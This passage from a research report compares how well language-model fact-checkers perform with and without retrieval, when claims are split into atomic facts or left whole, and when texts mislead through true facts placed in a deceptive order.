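As before, F1 combines the share of a verifier's rejections that are correct (precision) with the share of unsupported facts that it rejects (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The table gives F1 scores out of 100. Correctly accepting a supported fact adds nothing to the score, so a verifier that accepts every fact scores 0. A verifier that rejects every fact has perfect recall, so it can score quite well on texts full of errors. LLaMA is a family of open models from Meta. Inst-LLaMA 7B, the small model in the earlier comparison of score errors, has extra training in following instructions.

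| Verifier | InstructGPT's texts | ChatGPT's texts | PerplexityAI's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects every fact | 71.4 | 58.3 | 30.9 |
| Guesses at random | 52.2 | 45.0 | 25.7 |
| LLaMA 65B from memory | 22.2 | 20.0 | 18.6 |
| LLaMA 65B with passages | 54.6 | 42.1 | 36.1 |
| Inst-LLaMA 7B from memory | 61.2 | 52.2 | 31.4 |
| Inst-LLaMA 7B with passages | 78.7 | 61.9 | 51.1 |
| ChatGPT from memory | 40.0 | 25.4 | 25.4 |
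| ChatGPT with passages | 87.5 | 80.2 | 65.8 |

Without the passages, ChatGPT did no better than random guessing on any of the three sets. Its main fault was accepting nearly everything. It accepted about 90% of the facts in its own biographies, though Wikipedia supported only 58%. These shares and the F1 scores imply that ChatGPT caught roughly one in six of the unsupported facts from memory and about three in four with the passages.

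The score error hid this failure on PerplexityAI's texts, where ChatGPT's estimate from memory was off by only 3.3 points.

The search method made little difference. A standard word-matching method came within a point of two neural ones. But all three searched only the Wikipedia page about the person, so the verifier never had to find the right document, which is often the hard part.

Min and colleagues also tested a way to check facts without an outside source. The model that wrote a biography produced several more about the same person, and the verifier checked each fact against those and took a majority vote. With Inst-LLaMA 7B as the verifier, this method scored 66.0 on InstructGPT's texts and 48.4 on ChatGPT's, well below the 78.7 and 61.9 it scored with Wikipedia. If a model repeats the same mistake in every biography, comparing them won't reveal it.

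### The same passages with different models

Models given the same passages performed very differently, so search is not the whole explanation. Replacing Inst-LLaMA 7B with ChatGPT raised F1 by 9 to 18 points, and replacing LLaMA 65B with ChatGPT raised it by 30 or more. Size was a poor predictor of performance, since LLaMA 65B has about nine times as many parameters as Inst-LLaMA 7B but scored at least 15 points lower on every set. On two of the three sets, LLaMA 65B would have scored higher by rejecting every fact.

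The passages also helped the better reader more, adding 40 to 55 points to ChatGPT's scores but only 10 to 20 to Inst-LLaMA 7B's. Without the passages, Inst-LLaMA 7B scored higher than ChatGPT. That is weak evidence of what either model knew, because Inst-LLaMA 7B rejected about half of the facts in the first two sets, and a model that rejects that many will catch many unsupported ones by chance.

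Adding FActScore's second test, which hides each word in turn, could make up for some of a model's weakness. It raised LLaMA 65B's F1 by 19 to 26 points, to roughly the level of Inst-LLaMA 7B with the same test. ChatGPT's scores fell slightly, since it was already less prone to the errors the test prevents.

Taking the passages away from ChatGPT hurt performance more than replacing ChatGPT with either of the other models and keeping the passages. This supports the search explanation, but only for a verifier that can read the passages well.

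### The errors that remained

Min and colleagues examined 30 facts that ChatGPT had judged wrongly even with the passages:

| Cause of the error | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| The passages held no direct evidence for or against the fact | 70% |
| Other passages distracted the model | 17% |
| The fact did not make sense without its context | 7% |
| The model was wrong despite having the right passage | 3% |
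| The annotators had made a mistake | 3% |

Only one of the 30 errors was a plain misreading of the right passage. In the cases where other passages had distracted ChatGPT, it gave the correct verdict when it was given only the relevant one. This small sample suggests that by 2023 the verifier could already read well enough to check facts of this kind, and that most of the remaining errors came from the passages it was given.

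Better search can't remove all the errors in the largest group, because five passages can't show that the rest of a page doesn't mention a fact, such as Julia Faye's supposed role in *Cleopatra*. Ought's judges also overlooked missing evidence. In fact-checking, the limit on how much the verifier reads contributed to the problem, and factored cognition imposes the same limit on its workers. A verifier that could read the whole page would have a better chance of judging these facts correctly.

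### Ought's search system for web questions

In 2019 Ought built a system that had both search and division of labour, but used a much weaker model, GPT-2. The model broke a question into subquestions, and the system sent these to Google and combined the results into an answer. Ought tested it on Complex Web Questions, a public dataset with questions such as "Where is the end of the river that originates in Shannon Pot?" About 30% of its answers were correct.

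The dataset suits this approach unusually well. In *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*, Talmor and Berant (2018) took simple questions that came with database queries, used rules to make the queries more complicated, and paid people to phrase the results naturally, so nearly all of the 34,689 questions have a known division into parts. One question is which city hosted the Euro 2012 football tournament and is the birthplace of the author of *Without End*. Two authors have used that title: Ken Follett, born in Cardiff, and Adam Zagajewski, born in Lviv. Of these two cities, only Lviv was a host, so it is the answer.

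Splitting helped on these questions. Talmor and Berant's system got 20.8% right when it sent the whole question to Google and 27.5% when it could split the question first. They also answered 100 of the questions themselves, using Google for up to four minutes each, and got 63% right. Their follow-up, *Repartitioning of the ComplexWebQuestions Dataset* (2018), reported that variants of the same question had ended up in both the training and test data. On a corrected version, their best system scored 34.2%. Ought's 30% was therefore respectable for its time, although Ought did not say which version it had used.

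The score was still less than half of what people achieved with the same search engine. Search and decomposition were not enough with a model as weak as GPT-2, even on questions designed to be split into parts. Ought did not report how many errors came from splitting questions badly, from bad search results or from combining answers badly, so it is impossible to tell from the score which step failed.

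A second project suggests that GPT-2 had difficulty splitting questions into steps. Ought trained it on estimation questions, such as how many cells an adult frog has, which a person can estimate by dividing the frog's volume by the volume of a cell. GPT-2 learned such steps only when the examples followed a rigid format, and even then its steps matched the human ones only 15% of the time. Ought described the two projects as weak early evidence that training language models to decompose questions might be promising.

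The system also had to produce answers, whereas a fact-checker only judges them. Min and colleagues tested the effect of this difference. They turned each fact into a question, had Inst-LLaMA 7B answer it from the same kind of passages, and compared its answer with the expected one, instead of asking the model whether the fact was true. F1, averaged here over supported and unsupported facts, fell from 78.9 to 65.3 on InstructGPT's texts and from 69.2 to 47.3 on PerplexityAI's. Many of the questions were too vague. For example, the model correctly answered "vice president" when asked what Samuel Oboh's job was, but the expected answer was "architect", so the method rejected a true fact.

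### Current models on the same questions

Systems with newer models do far better on Complex Web Questions. In *Explore-over-Graph*, El Khatib and Difallah (2026) tested several models with and without access to Freebase, the knowledge graph from which the questions came. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as a "spouse" link from Prince William to Catherine. Their method resembles Ought's in outline. A model splits the question into subquestions, looks for links that might answer them, and decides whether it has found enough. They also ran it after removing 40% of the links needed to reach each answer.

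| Model | From memory | With the graph | With 40% of the needed links removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.1% | 64.4% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4 | 55.5% | 72.0% | 64.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 77.6% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% | 80.5% | 75.9% |

From memory alone, GPT-5.5 got more than twice Ought's score. It also did better than Talmor and Berant did with Google, though their time limit was tight and the scoring may have differed. Access to the graph raised GPT-5.5's score by 6.5 points and Claude Opus 4.8's by about 15. On this dataset, the change of model since 2019 has therefore mattered more than access to a source. ChatGPT's results on biographies would suggest the opposite.

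One likely reason is that the biographies included very obscure people, about whom a model remembers little. Another is that the questions have been public since 2018, so newer models may have seen them in training. El Khatib and Difallah note that a model's scores when answering from memory don't show whether this happened. Their comparison also differs from Ought's system in that it uses a knowledge graph, which is tidier than the web. They didn't test a version that uses the graph without splitting the question.

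Access to a source can even make a weak model less accurate. With an older method of exploring the graph, GPT-3.5 scored 47.2%, compared with 54.1% from memory. El Khatib and Difallah took the 47.2% figure from another paper. With the same method, GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%, four points above its score from memory. El Khatib and Difallah's own method still made errors, mainly because it failed to retrieve the right link, much as ChatGPT's errors in 2023 had come mainly from missing passages.

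Differences of a few points on this dataset mean little. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, inspected 300 of its items by hand and judged only 49.3% of them correct. Some listed answers were wrong, incomplete or out of date, and some questions were too ambiguous to have one answer. Systems score by matching the listed answer, so a high score partly reflects agreement with flawed items. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) found that a widely used extract of the graph contains no path to a listed answer for 683 of the 3,531 test questions. According to *RouterKGQA* (2026), papers also define a correct answer inconsistently, so it is hard to rank El Khatib and Difallah's results against, for example, the 76.9% that *TRACE* (2026) reports with GPT-4.1 and the graph. None of these problems is large enough to explain the rise from 30% to around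 80%.

### Recent verifiers with and without search

Newer models are also better at verifying claims from memory. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on nine sets of claims. It measured how often a verifier gives a higher falsehood score to a randomly chosen false claim than to a randomly chosen true one. Guessing achieves 50% on this measure, and a perfect verifier achieves 100%.

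| Verifier | From memory | With five Google snippets |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 69.1% | 76.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 72.2% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.0% | Not tested |

Search helped all three small models, especially those that did worst from memory, and brought their scores within two points of each other. Yet GPT-4.1, a much larger model, did better from memory than any of them did with search. In 2023, by contrast, ChatGPT from memory did worse than both LLaMA models with passages. The averages may overstate how well models do from memory, because some of the nine sets contain claims as simple as "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland". Vazhentsev and colleagues consider the sets generated from such templates largely saturated.

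Memory was much less useful for political claims. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Without search, standard models had an average F1 across the six ratings of only about 0.1 to 0.3, where 1 is a perfect score. Models trained to reason at length did little better, and one did worse.

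Turning on web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and its smaller version's by 0.35. The two Gemini 2.0 models that could search did worse with search than without it. One cited a web page in only 14 of about 6,100 answers and the other in none, so they may barely have used the results. Models differ in how well they search, so giving one a search tool doesn't guarantee that it will find anything useful.

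GPT-4o's large gain also calls for some caution. In 46% of its answers, it linked to the PolitiFact article that rated the claim, so it could look up the verdict instead of working one out. It couldn't do that for a claim nobody had checked yet. The study's best result, a score of 0.90 for GPT-4o with summaries of PolitiFact articles, has the same problem because each summary ended with the verdict. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that access to the right information limits these models more than their reasoning does. Their results fit that view, but a test requires very little reasoning when the evidence includes the answer.

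The 2023 pattern therefore holds only in part. Search still improves most verifiers, sometimes greatly, but a strong model without search is no longer close to guessing on ordinary facts. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o are now old models, and the results for GPT-5.5 suggest that memory has improved further. Search will probably remain necessary for obscure people, recent events and anything else a model could not have learned in training. OpenAI still gave its graders web access when it measured GPT-5's errors.

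### What search gives a verifier

Search gives the verifier an external standard of truth. In FActScore this is partly by definition, because a fact counts as supported only if Wikipedia supports it. A verifier without Wikipedia has to guess what is on the page. Two verifiers who disagree about a date can also settle the matter by looking at the same sentence. Ought's judges could trust the wording of a quotation, but no sentence in a review stated whether the expert had interpreted it correctly.

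ChatGPT corrected its own errors better when it had a source to consult. Min and colleagues asked it to repair false sentences in biographies it had written, and measured how far the words it added overlapped with those that human editors had added. With no help it scored 6.8 out of 100. Telling it which facts were wrong raised the score to 10.0, giving it Wikipedia passages raised it to 16.8, and doing both raised it to 28.3. Knowing which facts were wrong therefore added 11.5 points when the model had the passages, but only 3.2 when it didn't.

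Search also lets a verifier look beyond the piece it was given. FActScore's verifier reads at most about 1,280 tokens of Wikipedia per fact, but the passages are chosen for that fact and can come from anywhere on the page. Ought's judges saw only what the experts chose to show them, and one expert might be defending a false claim. Search therefore lets a worker draw on more of a source, even if it still reads very little at a time. Some of the benefit may come from choosing separate evidence for each fact, but these tests do not isolate that effect.

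All of these comparisons concern facts or questions with short answers. None of them gave a search tool to people or models judging the steps of an argument, so they do not show that search would have made Ought's experiments succeed. Search might have helped with the false claim about high-school activists, because a judge who searched the review for the characters' ages could have found the Stanford-trained medic. It seems less likely to have helped with the claim about the film banned in China, because the judges had overlooked a gap in subclaims they could already see. A search would have returned more passages about the film's politics and release, but the judges would still have had to notice what was missing from them.

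## What happens when the splitting is removed

Min and colleagues varied the search and the verifier, but always used biographies that people had already split into facts. An experimenter can test what the splitting contributes by giving the same verifier the same claims both whole and split.

### Single sentences

*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) ran this test on ten datasets in which people had marked whether a document supports a claim. Most of the claims were sentences written by language models. One of these sentences summarises an interview: some airlines argue that weather and labour problems are beyond their control, but experts disagree. It contains four atomic facts, one of which is wrong because the expert in the interview accepts that airlines cannot control the weather.

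The measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims a verifier accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Guessing scores 50%. GPT-4 scored 75.3% on whole claims. It scored 75.6% when it judged each atomic fact separately under the weakest-link rule, and the cost of the test rose from $107 to $212. On individual datasets, splitting made checking two to four times as expensive. The scores of seven smaller verifiers changed by between −3.3 and +1.2 points.

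GPT-4 did no worse when the claims were split, which is what the factored cognition hypothesis predicts. But it could already handle the whole claims equally well. It also read the same document either way, so the test split the claims but not the reading.

Tang and colleagues also trained a small verifier, MiniCheck, to check every fact in a sentence at once. To make its training data, GPT-3.5 split claims into atomic facts, and for each fact GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported it only when combined. GPT-4 then wrote one document containing all these sentences and other documents that each left out one sentence. To tell these documents apart, a model has to attend to every fact in the claim. With 770 million parameters, MiniCheck scored 74.7% on whole claims, almost as high as GPT-4's score. Splitting the claims first lowered MiniCheck's score to 73.3%, so the trained verifier no longer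 needed the splitting that had helped to train it.

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) compared checking a text whole with checking it in pieces, for both short claims and longer answers. The software searched Wikipedia or Google once for each piece, or once for an unsplit text. The verifier scored each piece between 0 and 1, and a text passed if the harmonic mean of its scores was above 0.5. This rule is stricter than averaging but more lenient than the weakest-link rule. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.63, but their harmonic mean is 0.25, so the text fails.

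The table gives balanced accuracy for two of the three splitting methods they tried. FActScore's method splits as finely as possible, while VeriScore's extracts only verifiable statements. AlignScore is a small, older verifier, and MiniCheck here is a later version with 7 billion parameters.

| Texts | Verifier | Whole | VeriScore's split | FActScore's split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.9 |
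| | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 71.1 |
| Political claims | AlignScore | 51.4 | 53.9 | 56.5 |
| | MiniCheck | 59.5 | 59.3 | 56.7 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 58.4 | 59.4 | 58.1 |
| ChatGPT answers | AlignScore | 50.9 | 56.1 | 54.5 |
| | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 57.9 |
| Bing Chat answers | AlignScore | 50.2 | 51.8 | 53.0 |
| | MiniCheck | 52.2 | 56.9 | 50.7 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 54.6 | 54.2 | 49.6 |

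The clearest result is on the Wikipedia claims, where MiniCheck was good at the task and every kind of splitting made it worse. Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak verifiers and hurt strong ones. Splitting improved AlignScore in most cases, but its performance stayed close to guessing. For GPT-4o-mini, the splitting method mattered more. VeriScore's coarser split made little difference, while FActScore's split lowered the model's score by five to seven points on the longer answers.

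### Longer answers

Splitting could plausibly help more with long texts, because no single passage is likely to support everything in them. Hu and colleagues report that FActScore's split raised MiniCheck's F1 on ChatGPT's answers from 48.1 to 67.5, but its balanced accuracy fell slightly. F1 here measures how well a verifier identifies supported texts, and accepting every answer would have given an F1 of 70. With the split, MiniCheck accepted 81% of the supported answers instead of 38%, but the published figures imply that it also accepted 68% of the unsupported ones instead of 25%.

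GPT-4o-mini moved in the opposite direction on Bing Chat's answers, which FActScore's method split into 58 pieces on average. It accepted 84% of the supported answers when they were whole but only 17% when they were split. It also accepted about 18% of the unsupported answers when they were split, so its verdicts no longer distinguished the two. In both cases, splitting mainly changed how readily the verifier accepted an answer and did little to help it tell supported answers from unsupported ones.

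A further experiment varied the length of the text and the number of pieces separately. Hu and colleagues assembled 3,000 passages of one to nine sentences from Bing Chat's answers and had GPT-4o split each into a fixed number of pieces. Some of the F1 scores, with 1 as a perfect score, were:

| Length of passage | Whole | Best number of pieces | Nine pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 0.94 | 0.94 (left whole) | 0.85 |
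| Five sentences | 0.75 | 0.86 (three or four) | 0.79 |
| Nine sentences | 0.62 | 0.73 (six) | 0.62 |

This is the best evidence that splitting helps with long texts, although F1 may again exaggerate the gain. The best number of pieces never exceeded the number of sentences, so the pieces did not need to be smaller than a sentence. FActScore's method splits text into much smaller pieces.

Another of their tests is harder to interpret. They lengthened the Wikipedia claims by adding the sentences that came before them, and MiniCheck's balanced accuracy on the undivided texts fell from 80.0% to 55.5%. Splitting the longer texts raised accuracy by up to one point. But each longer text kept the label of its final claim, even if one of the added sentences lacked support, so some of MiniCheck's correct rejections may have counted as errors.

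### Easier judgments and extra noise

Hu and colleagues explain the mixed results as a trade-off. Let *A*(*k*) be a verifier's accuracy on a text of complexity *k*, and let *e* be the chance that a search returns misleading material. Checking the text whole has accuracy *A*(*k*ₒ)(1 − *e*), where *k*ₒ is the complexity of the original text. Checking it in pieces has accuracy *A*(*k*ₛ)(1 − *E*), where *k*ₛ is the lower complexity of the pieces and *E* combines the errors from splitting and from the extra searches.

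Suppose *e* is 5% and *E* is 20%. If a weak verifier is 70% accurate on whole texts and 90% accurate on pieces, splitting raises its overall accuracy from about 67% to 72%. For a strong verifier that improves only from 88% to 92%, overall accuracy falls from about 84% to 74%. Hu and colleagues did not measure *e* or *E*, and the formula leaves out the rule for combining verdicts, which can matter as much as either. The formula still shows why splitting should help less as verifiers improve.

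They also examined cases in which whole checking had been right and split checking wrong, and found four kinds of error in the splits:

- **Omission.** One sentence stated that France cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistanis because Imran Khan had criticised President Macron. The pieces mentioned the cancelled visas and the deportations that followed, but not the reason. In another case, a claim that other countries had proved the US drug regulator wrong about hydroxychloroquine became "Other countries have proved something."
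- **Ambiguity.** A sentence about tuberculosis yielded the piece "The bacterium was discovered by Robert Koch", which does not identify the bacterium.
- **Over-splitting.** An answer about a Russian fighter aircraft produced pieces such as "I am an AI language model."
- **Changed meaning.** A false claim that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund turned into four statements that they did not. A verifier that correctly accepts all four will pass the false claim.

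FActScore's method mostly erred by splitting answers too finely, while VeriScore's more often left out context. When GPT-4o reviewed and repaired the splits, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy on ChatGPT's answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0% with FActScore's method and from 67.3% to 68.3% with VeriScore's. Bad splits had therefore caused much of the lost accuracy. The better result was still only three points above the 65.3% for whole answers, a gap that chance alone can produce with 184 answers.

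### Two results on numerical claims

Splitting brought a large gain in *QUANTEMP* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024), which collected 15,514 claims from fact-checking organisations, all containing numbers or dates. A model turned each claim into yes-or-no subquestions, and software searched for evidence on each one. A small classifier then labelled the claim true, false or conflicting (partly right). Splitting raised the classifier's macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, from 52.5 to 57.1 out of 100 overall and from 40.7 to 53.6 for claims that compare quantities.

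One claim was that under a Republican plan, American families making $86,000 would see an average tax increase of $794. The evidence mentions an increase for only 8 million of the nearly 122 million households in the lower income groups. The classifier labeled the claim conflicting when the search used the claim itself, but correctly labeled it false when the search used subquestions.

V and colleagues attribute the gain from subquestions to better evidence. The gain did not come from supplying more text, since both versions of the test gave the classifier three passages. They divided the search for evidence but not the judgment, because one classifier read the whole claim with all the subquestions and passages. A second way of splitting the claims raised macro-F1 by only about one point, so the gain also depended on asking good questions.

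A year later, *Think Right, Not More* (Chungkham, V and colleagues, 2025) used the same dataset with a language model that wrote ten separate lines of reasoning for each claim. When the final verdict was the majority of the ten, macro-F1 was almost the same for claims split into subquestions (46.4) as for whole claims (46.2). When another model, trained to recognise good reasoning, chose the best of the ten lines, macro-F1 rose to 53.2 for whole claims but only 51.8 for split ones. Most of that difference came from conflicting claims, where F1 was 40.3 for whole claims and 35.2 for split ones.

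Chungkham and colleagues found that some subquestions concerned side issues and led the model away from the point. They also think that ten attempts at a claim already cover its different aspects, so the subquestions add less. The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model even then, and the loss was modest. Still, the model did best when its extra computation went to the whole claim.

### Evidence chosen for each subclaim

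If splitting helps mainly by improving the evidence, it should work best when every subclaim comes with its own relevant passage. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, using rumours posted on Twitter during five breaking news events. They split 399 complex claims into 1,169 subclaims. Annotators read news articles published within two days of each event, marked the fewest sentences that settled each subclaim as its aligned evidence, and labelled the subclaim true, false or unverified.

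The language model Qwen3-14B then judged whether each whole claim was true or false, leaving out claims that had remained unverified. In one version of the test it saw the undivided claim with all the evidence. In others it saw the subclaims, each followed either by the same full block of evidence or by its aligned evidence. The experimenters also varied whether the model received a label for each subclaim:

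| Claim and evidence | Subclaim labels | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole claim, all evidence | None | 0.564 | 0.607 |
| Subclaims, repeated evidence | Correct | 0.587 | 0.612 |
| Subclaims, aligned evidence | Correct | 0.627 | 0.656 |
| Subclaims, repeated evidence | None | 0.581 | 0.626 |
| Subclaims, aligned evidence | None | 0.549 | 0.622 |
| Subclaims, repeated evidence | Predicted by the model | 0.434 | 0.441 |
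| Subclaims, aligned evidence | Predicted by the model | 0.596 | 0.643 |

The rise from 0.564 to 0.587 could easily be chance, while the rise to 0.627 could not. Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting helps only when the evidence is aligned and the subclaim labels are reliable. The second condition is very demanding, because the model in the two best-known results was given the annotators' verdict on every subclaim. Without those labels, aligned evidence scored 0.549, below the whole claim, but its balanced accuracy was slightly higher, so aligned evidence alone made no clear difference.

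The labels were not enough by themselves either. They added only 0.006 to macro-F1 when the evidence was repeated, compared with 0.078 when it was aligned. One possible reason is that the long, repeated blocks of text made the labels harder for the model to use, but the experiment does not test this.

Oddly, the model also did no better with the correct labels. If a claim were false exactly when one of its subclaims was false, the model could have determined the answer from the labels alone. But annotators had marked about a third of the subclaims as unverified, and those labels do not settle whether the whole claim is true. The model still had to judge how the subclaims combined, as Ought's judges did at the top of a claim tree.

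The rows with predicted labels are closest to practice, though people still chose the aligned evidence. Their scores varied much more between runs, so 0.596 is not clearly better than 0.564. The drop to 0.434 is large enough to take seriously, and it suggests that wrong verdicts on subclaims do more harm when the model also has to sort through repeated evidence.

Akhter and colleagues also tried two other datasets, which had neither aligned evidence nor subclaim labels. On 1,181 claims from MMM-Fact, which has several sources for each claim, splitting with repeated evidence lowered macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. On 163 claims about COVID-19, it fell from 0.737 to 0.725, a difference that could be due to chance. All of these results come from a single model that always judged the subclaims together in one prompt. They therefore show how splitting affects a worker who sees everything, but not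 how separate workers would have done.

### How small the pieces should be

Splitting methods differ in how finely they divide a text. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) applied several methods to the same biographies. Depending on the method, they got between 20 and 42 pieces per biography that were supported by the original sentences. The FActScores also changed with the method, even though the biographies were the same. Even the finest method kept the date of Alfred Hitchcock's death as one piece, where a stricter one would have separated the month, day and year.

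Some splitting methods also produced statements that the original sentence did not support, and these counted against the model that had written the biography. When Wanner and colleagues removed all such statements, the FActScore rose in 80 of 84 comparisons. They recommend doing this with any splitting method.

The best size also depends on the verifier. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) started with atomic facts from FActScore's data and merged them in pairs, producing statements with two, four, eight and sixteen facts. With retrieval, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters was most confident about single facts. Inst-LLaMA 7B, the small verifier from the original FActScore tests, was most confident about two facts at a time, and a model trained on this data was most confident about four.

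Lu and colleagues trained a splitter to choose the size of the pieces that made a verifier most confident, measuring confidence as the gap between the probabilities the verifier gave to "true" and "false". Higher confidence usually came with higher accuracy, but not always. On PerplexityAI's texts, the splitter raised accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points for statements of two or four facts. On ChatGPT's four-fact statements, it gave the verifier with retrieval its highest confidence but its lowest accuracy, 65% compared with 84% for FActScore's method.

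Magomere and colleagues instead trained their splitter with rewards for correct verdicts and well-formed subclaims. It averaged about eight pieces per text and reached a macro-F1 of 71.8. FActScore's method averaged 23 pieces and scored 65.5, while the confidence-based splitter averaged fewer than two and scored 65.9. The confidence-based splitter also worked with a different verifier, so its lower score can't be attributed to the number of pieces alone. VeriScore's method also produced about eight pieces and scored within two points of the trained splitter, so most of the improvement over FActScore's method did not require this training.

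### Reasons to split when accuracy does not rise

A single verdict on a long text is often useless even when it is correct. A biography with two wrong facts out of 35 is correctly judged "not supported", but so is one that is wrong throughout. Splitting the text allows partial credit. The studies above compared yes-or-no verdicts or labels for whole claims. None had a model read an undivided biography and estimate what share of it is true, so they don't show whether splitting improves that estimate, the measure for which atomic fact-checking became known.

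Splitting also shows where the errors are. Wanner and colleagues use the invented sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." An editor told only that the sentence is false would have to recheck all of it, but could correct it at once if told that "French" and "food critic" are wrong. Small pieces are better for locating errors, even if a verifier would do as well with larger ones. Tang and colleagues advise against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy, but they accept that it makes a verifier's decisions easier to interpret.

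These may be the only benefits when the verifier is checking a single sentence and already has the relevant document. They matter more for a long answer, where a reader cannot easily find the faulty statement and different facts may need different sources. Tang and colleagues note that splitting may still be necessary to find those sources, even when a verifier can then judge the sentence whole. A system can therefore search for each fact separately and still give the verifier the whole text. OpenAI's grader for GPT-5 worked much like this.

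## Texts whose facts are true and whose message is false

Most inaccurate texts contain at least one false statement, so checking each statement can show that the text is inaccurate. But a text can also mislead with only true statements, through the order it puts them in or what it leaves out.

### True events in the wrong order

Suppose a nurse in a story misses her train, arrives late for work, loses her job and starts drinking. In a retelling, she starts drinking, arrives late for work and loses her job. All of these events are in the story, but readers of the retelling will conclude that she lost her job because of her drinking.

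Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test called MontageLie from texts that mislead in this way. They rearranged true events from a source into a deceptive narrative without inventing any events. The test has 1,303 cases and four levels of difficulty, which differ in how the events are shuffled. A checker scores each text against its source, and it should score faithful texts higher than deceptive ones.

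The measure, AUC-ROC, works like the one Vazhentsev and colleagues used for single claims, but compares a random faithful text with a random deceptive one and counts ties as half:

AUC = *P*(faithful > deceptive) + ½ *P*(faithful = deceptive).

The AUC here is out of 100, and guessing again scores 50. For example, if three faithful texts score 90, 80 and 70 and two deceptive ones score 85 and 70, they form six pairs of one faithful text and one deceptive one. The faithful text scores higher in three pairs and ties in one, so the AUC is 3.5 out of 6, or about 58.

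FActScore's method, using GPT-4o-mini, averaged an AUC of 50.5 on MontageLie. This follows almost directly from its formula, because reordering the facts doesn't change the share that are supported. Even a perfect verifier would give every text 100%, whether faithful or deceptive, and these ties would make its AUC exactly 50.

GPT-4o-mini averaged 64.2 when given each whole text and its source. This is better than chance, but the model still ranked more than a third of the pairs wrongly. None of the existing methods that Zheng and colleagues tested reached 65.

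They then developed DoveScore, which splits a text into facts and checks both the facts and whether the events come in the same order as in the source. It averaged 65.3, nearly 15 points above FActScore's method but only one point above GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text. At the "extreme" level, the best model that read the whole text did better than DoveScore.

These results are the clearest evidence so far that the structure of the task matters. The verifier had the source, so better search would not have helped, and no improvement in judging single facts can raise FActScore's method above chance. The false message comes from how the facts relate to each other, and the method discards that relation before verification. Ought's judges had faced a similar problem when true subclaims about a film did not together establish the main claim.

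Dividing the work could still succeed here, because the order of two events is also a small question that someone can check separately. A text with 30 events has only 29 neighbouring pairs, and if each pair is in the right order, so is the whole text. DoveScore's gain came from adding questions of this kind. The difficulty is knowing which relations to check. Order is an obvious one in a story, but an argument may depend on a contrast or an exception that no standard list of questions includes.

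The low score for whole-text reading is also consistent with the explanation based on model ability. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2025, and a current model might detect many more of the deceptive texts by reading them whole. A current model could also improve the results of a method like DoveScore, which still depends on the model to compare the events correctly.

Later work has moved from stories to posts and video. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports that selected true posts can lead AI agents to false conclusions. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) introduces a test made of real video footage that editors reordered or presented selectively.

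### Facts that lose their context

Splitting can also make an accurate text look wrong. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a sentence saying that, on a podcast about electric vehicles, John Smith's support for government regulations clashed with the host's free-market views. A splitter might reduce this to "John Smith supports government regulations." If a search finds that Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare, the verifier may reject the claim, even though this doesn't contradict the original sentence.

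This problem is hard to spot by reading the claim, because the claim looks complete. Some claims that do look incomplete cause no trouble. For example, one mentions "the court" whose split decision halted the Florida recount and helped secure Bush's presidency. The court isn't named, but only the US Supreme Court fits.

Metropolitansky and Larson therefore measured lost context by its effect on the verdict. They used four methods to split answers from Microsoft's Bing Chat into claims. For a sample of these claims, GPT-4o wrote a second version with as much of the missing context as possible. Software searched for evidence on each version separately, and GPT-4o judged whether the evidence supported that version.

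The added context changed the verdict for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the splitting method and the search engine. For another 7% to 10%, both versions passed, but the evidence found for the shorter claim did not support the fuller one. For instance, a statement that Miller has been described as the architect of Trump's immigration policies might be shortened to "Miller has been described as an architect". A search might then find a John Miller who designs buildings, so the verdict would be right but the evidence would be about the wrong person.

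These figures probably overestimate the effect of lost context, because some verdicts may have changed due to chance differences between two searches. With Google search and Claimify, the splitting method that Metropolitansky and Larson developed, 6.5% of claims passed only in the shorter version and 5.0% passed only in the fuller one. Because these changes mostly cancel out, the share of supported claims would shift by just 1.5 points, even though about four verdicts would differ in a text with 35 claims.

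True evidence about a different situation can mislead a model even when nothing has been split into parts. *MisleadQA* (2026) took questions that six models had answered correctly without help and added a true passage that did not apply to the question. The models then chose the wrong answer suggested by the passage 29% of the time on average. The rate was 16% to 26% for five of the models and 73% for the sixth, OLMo-2-13B.

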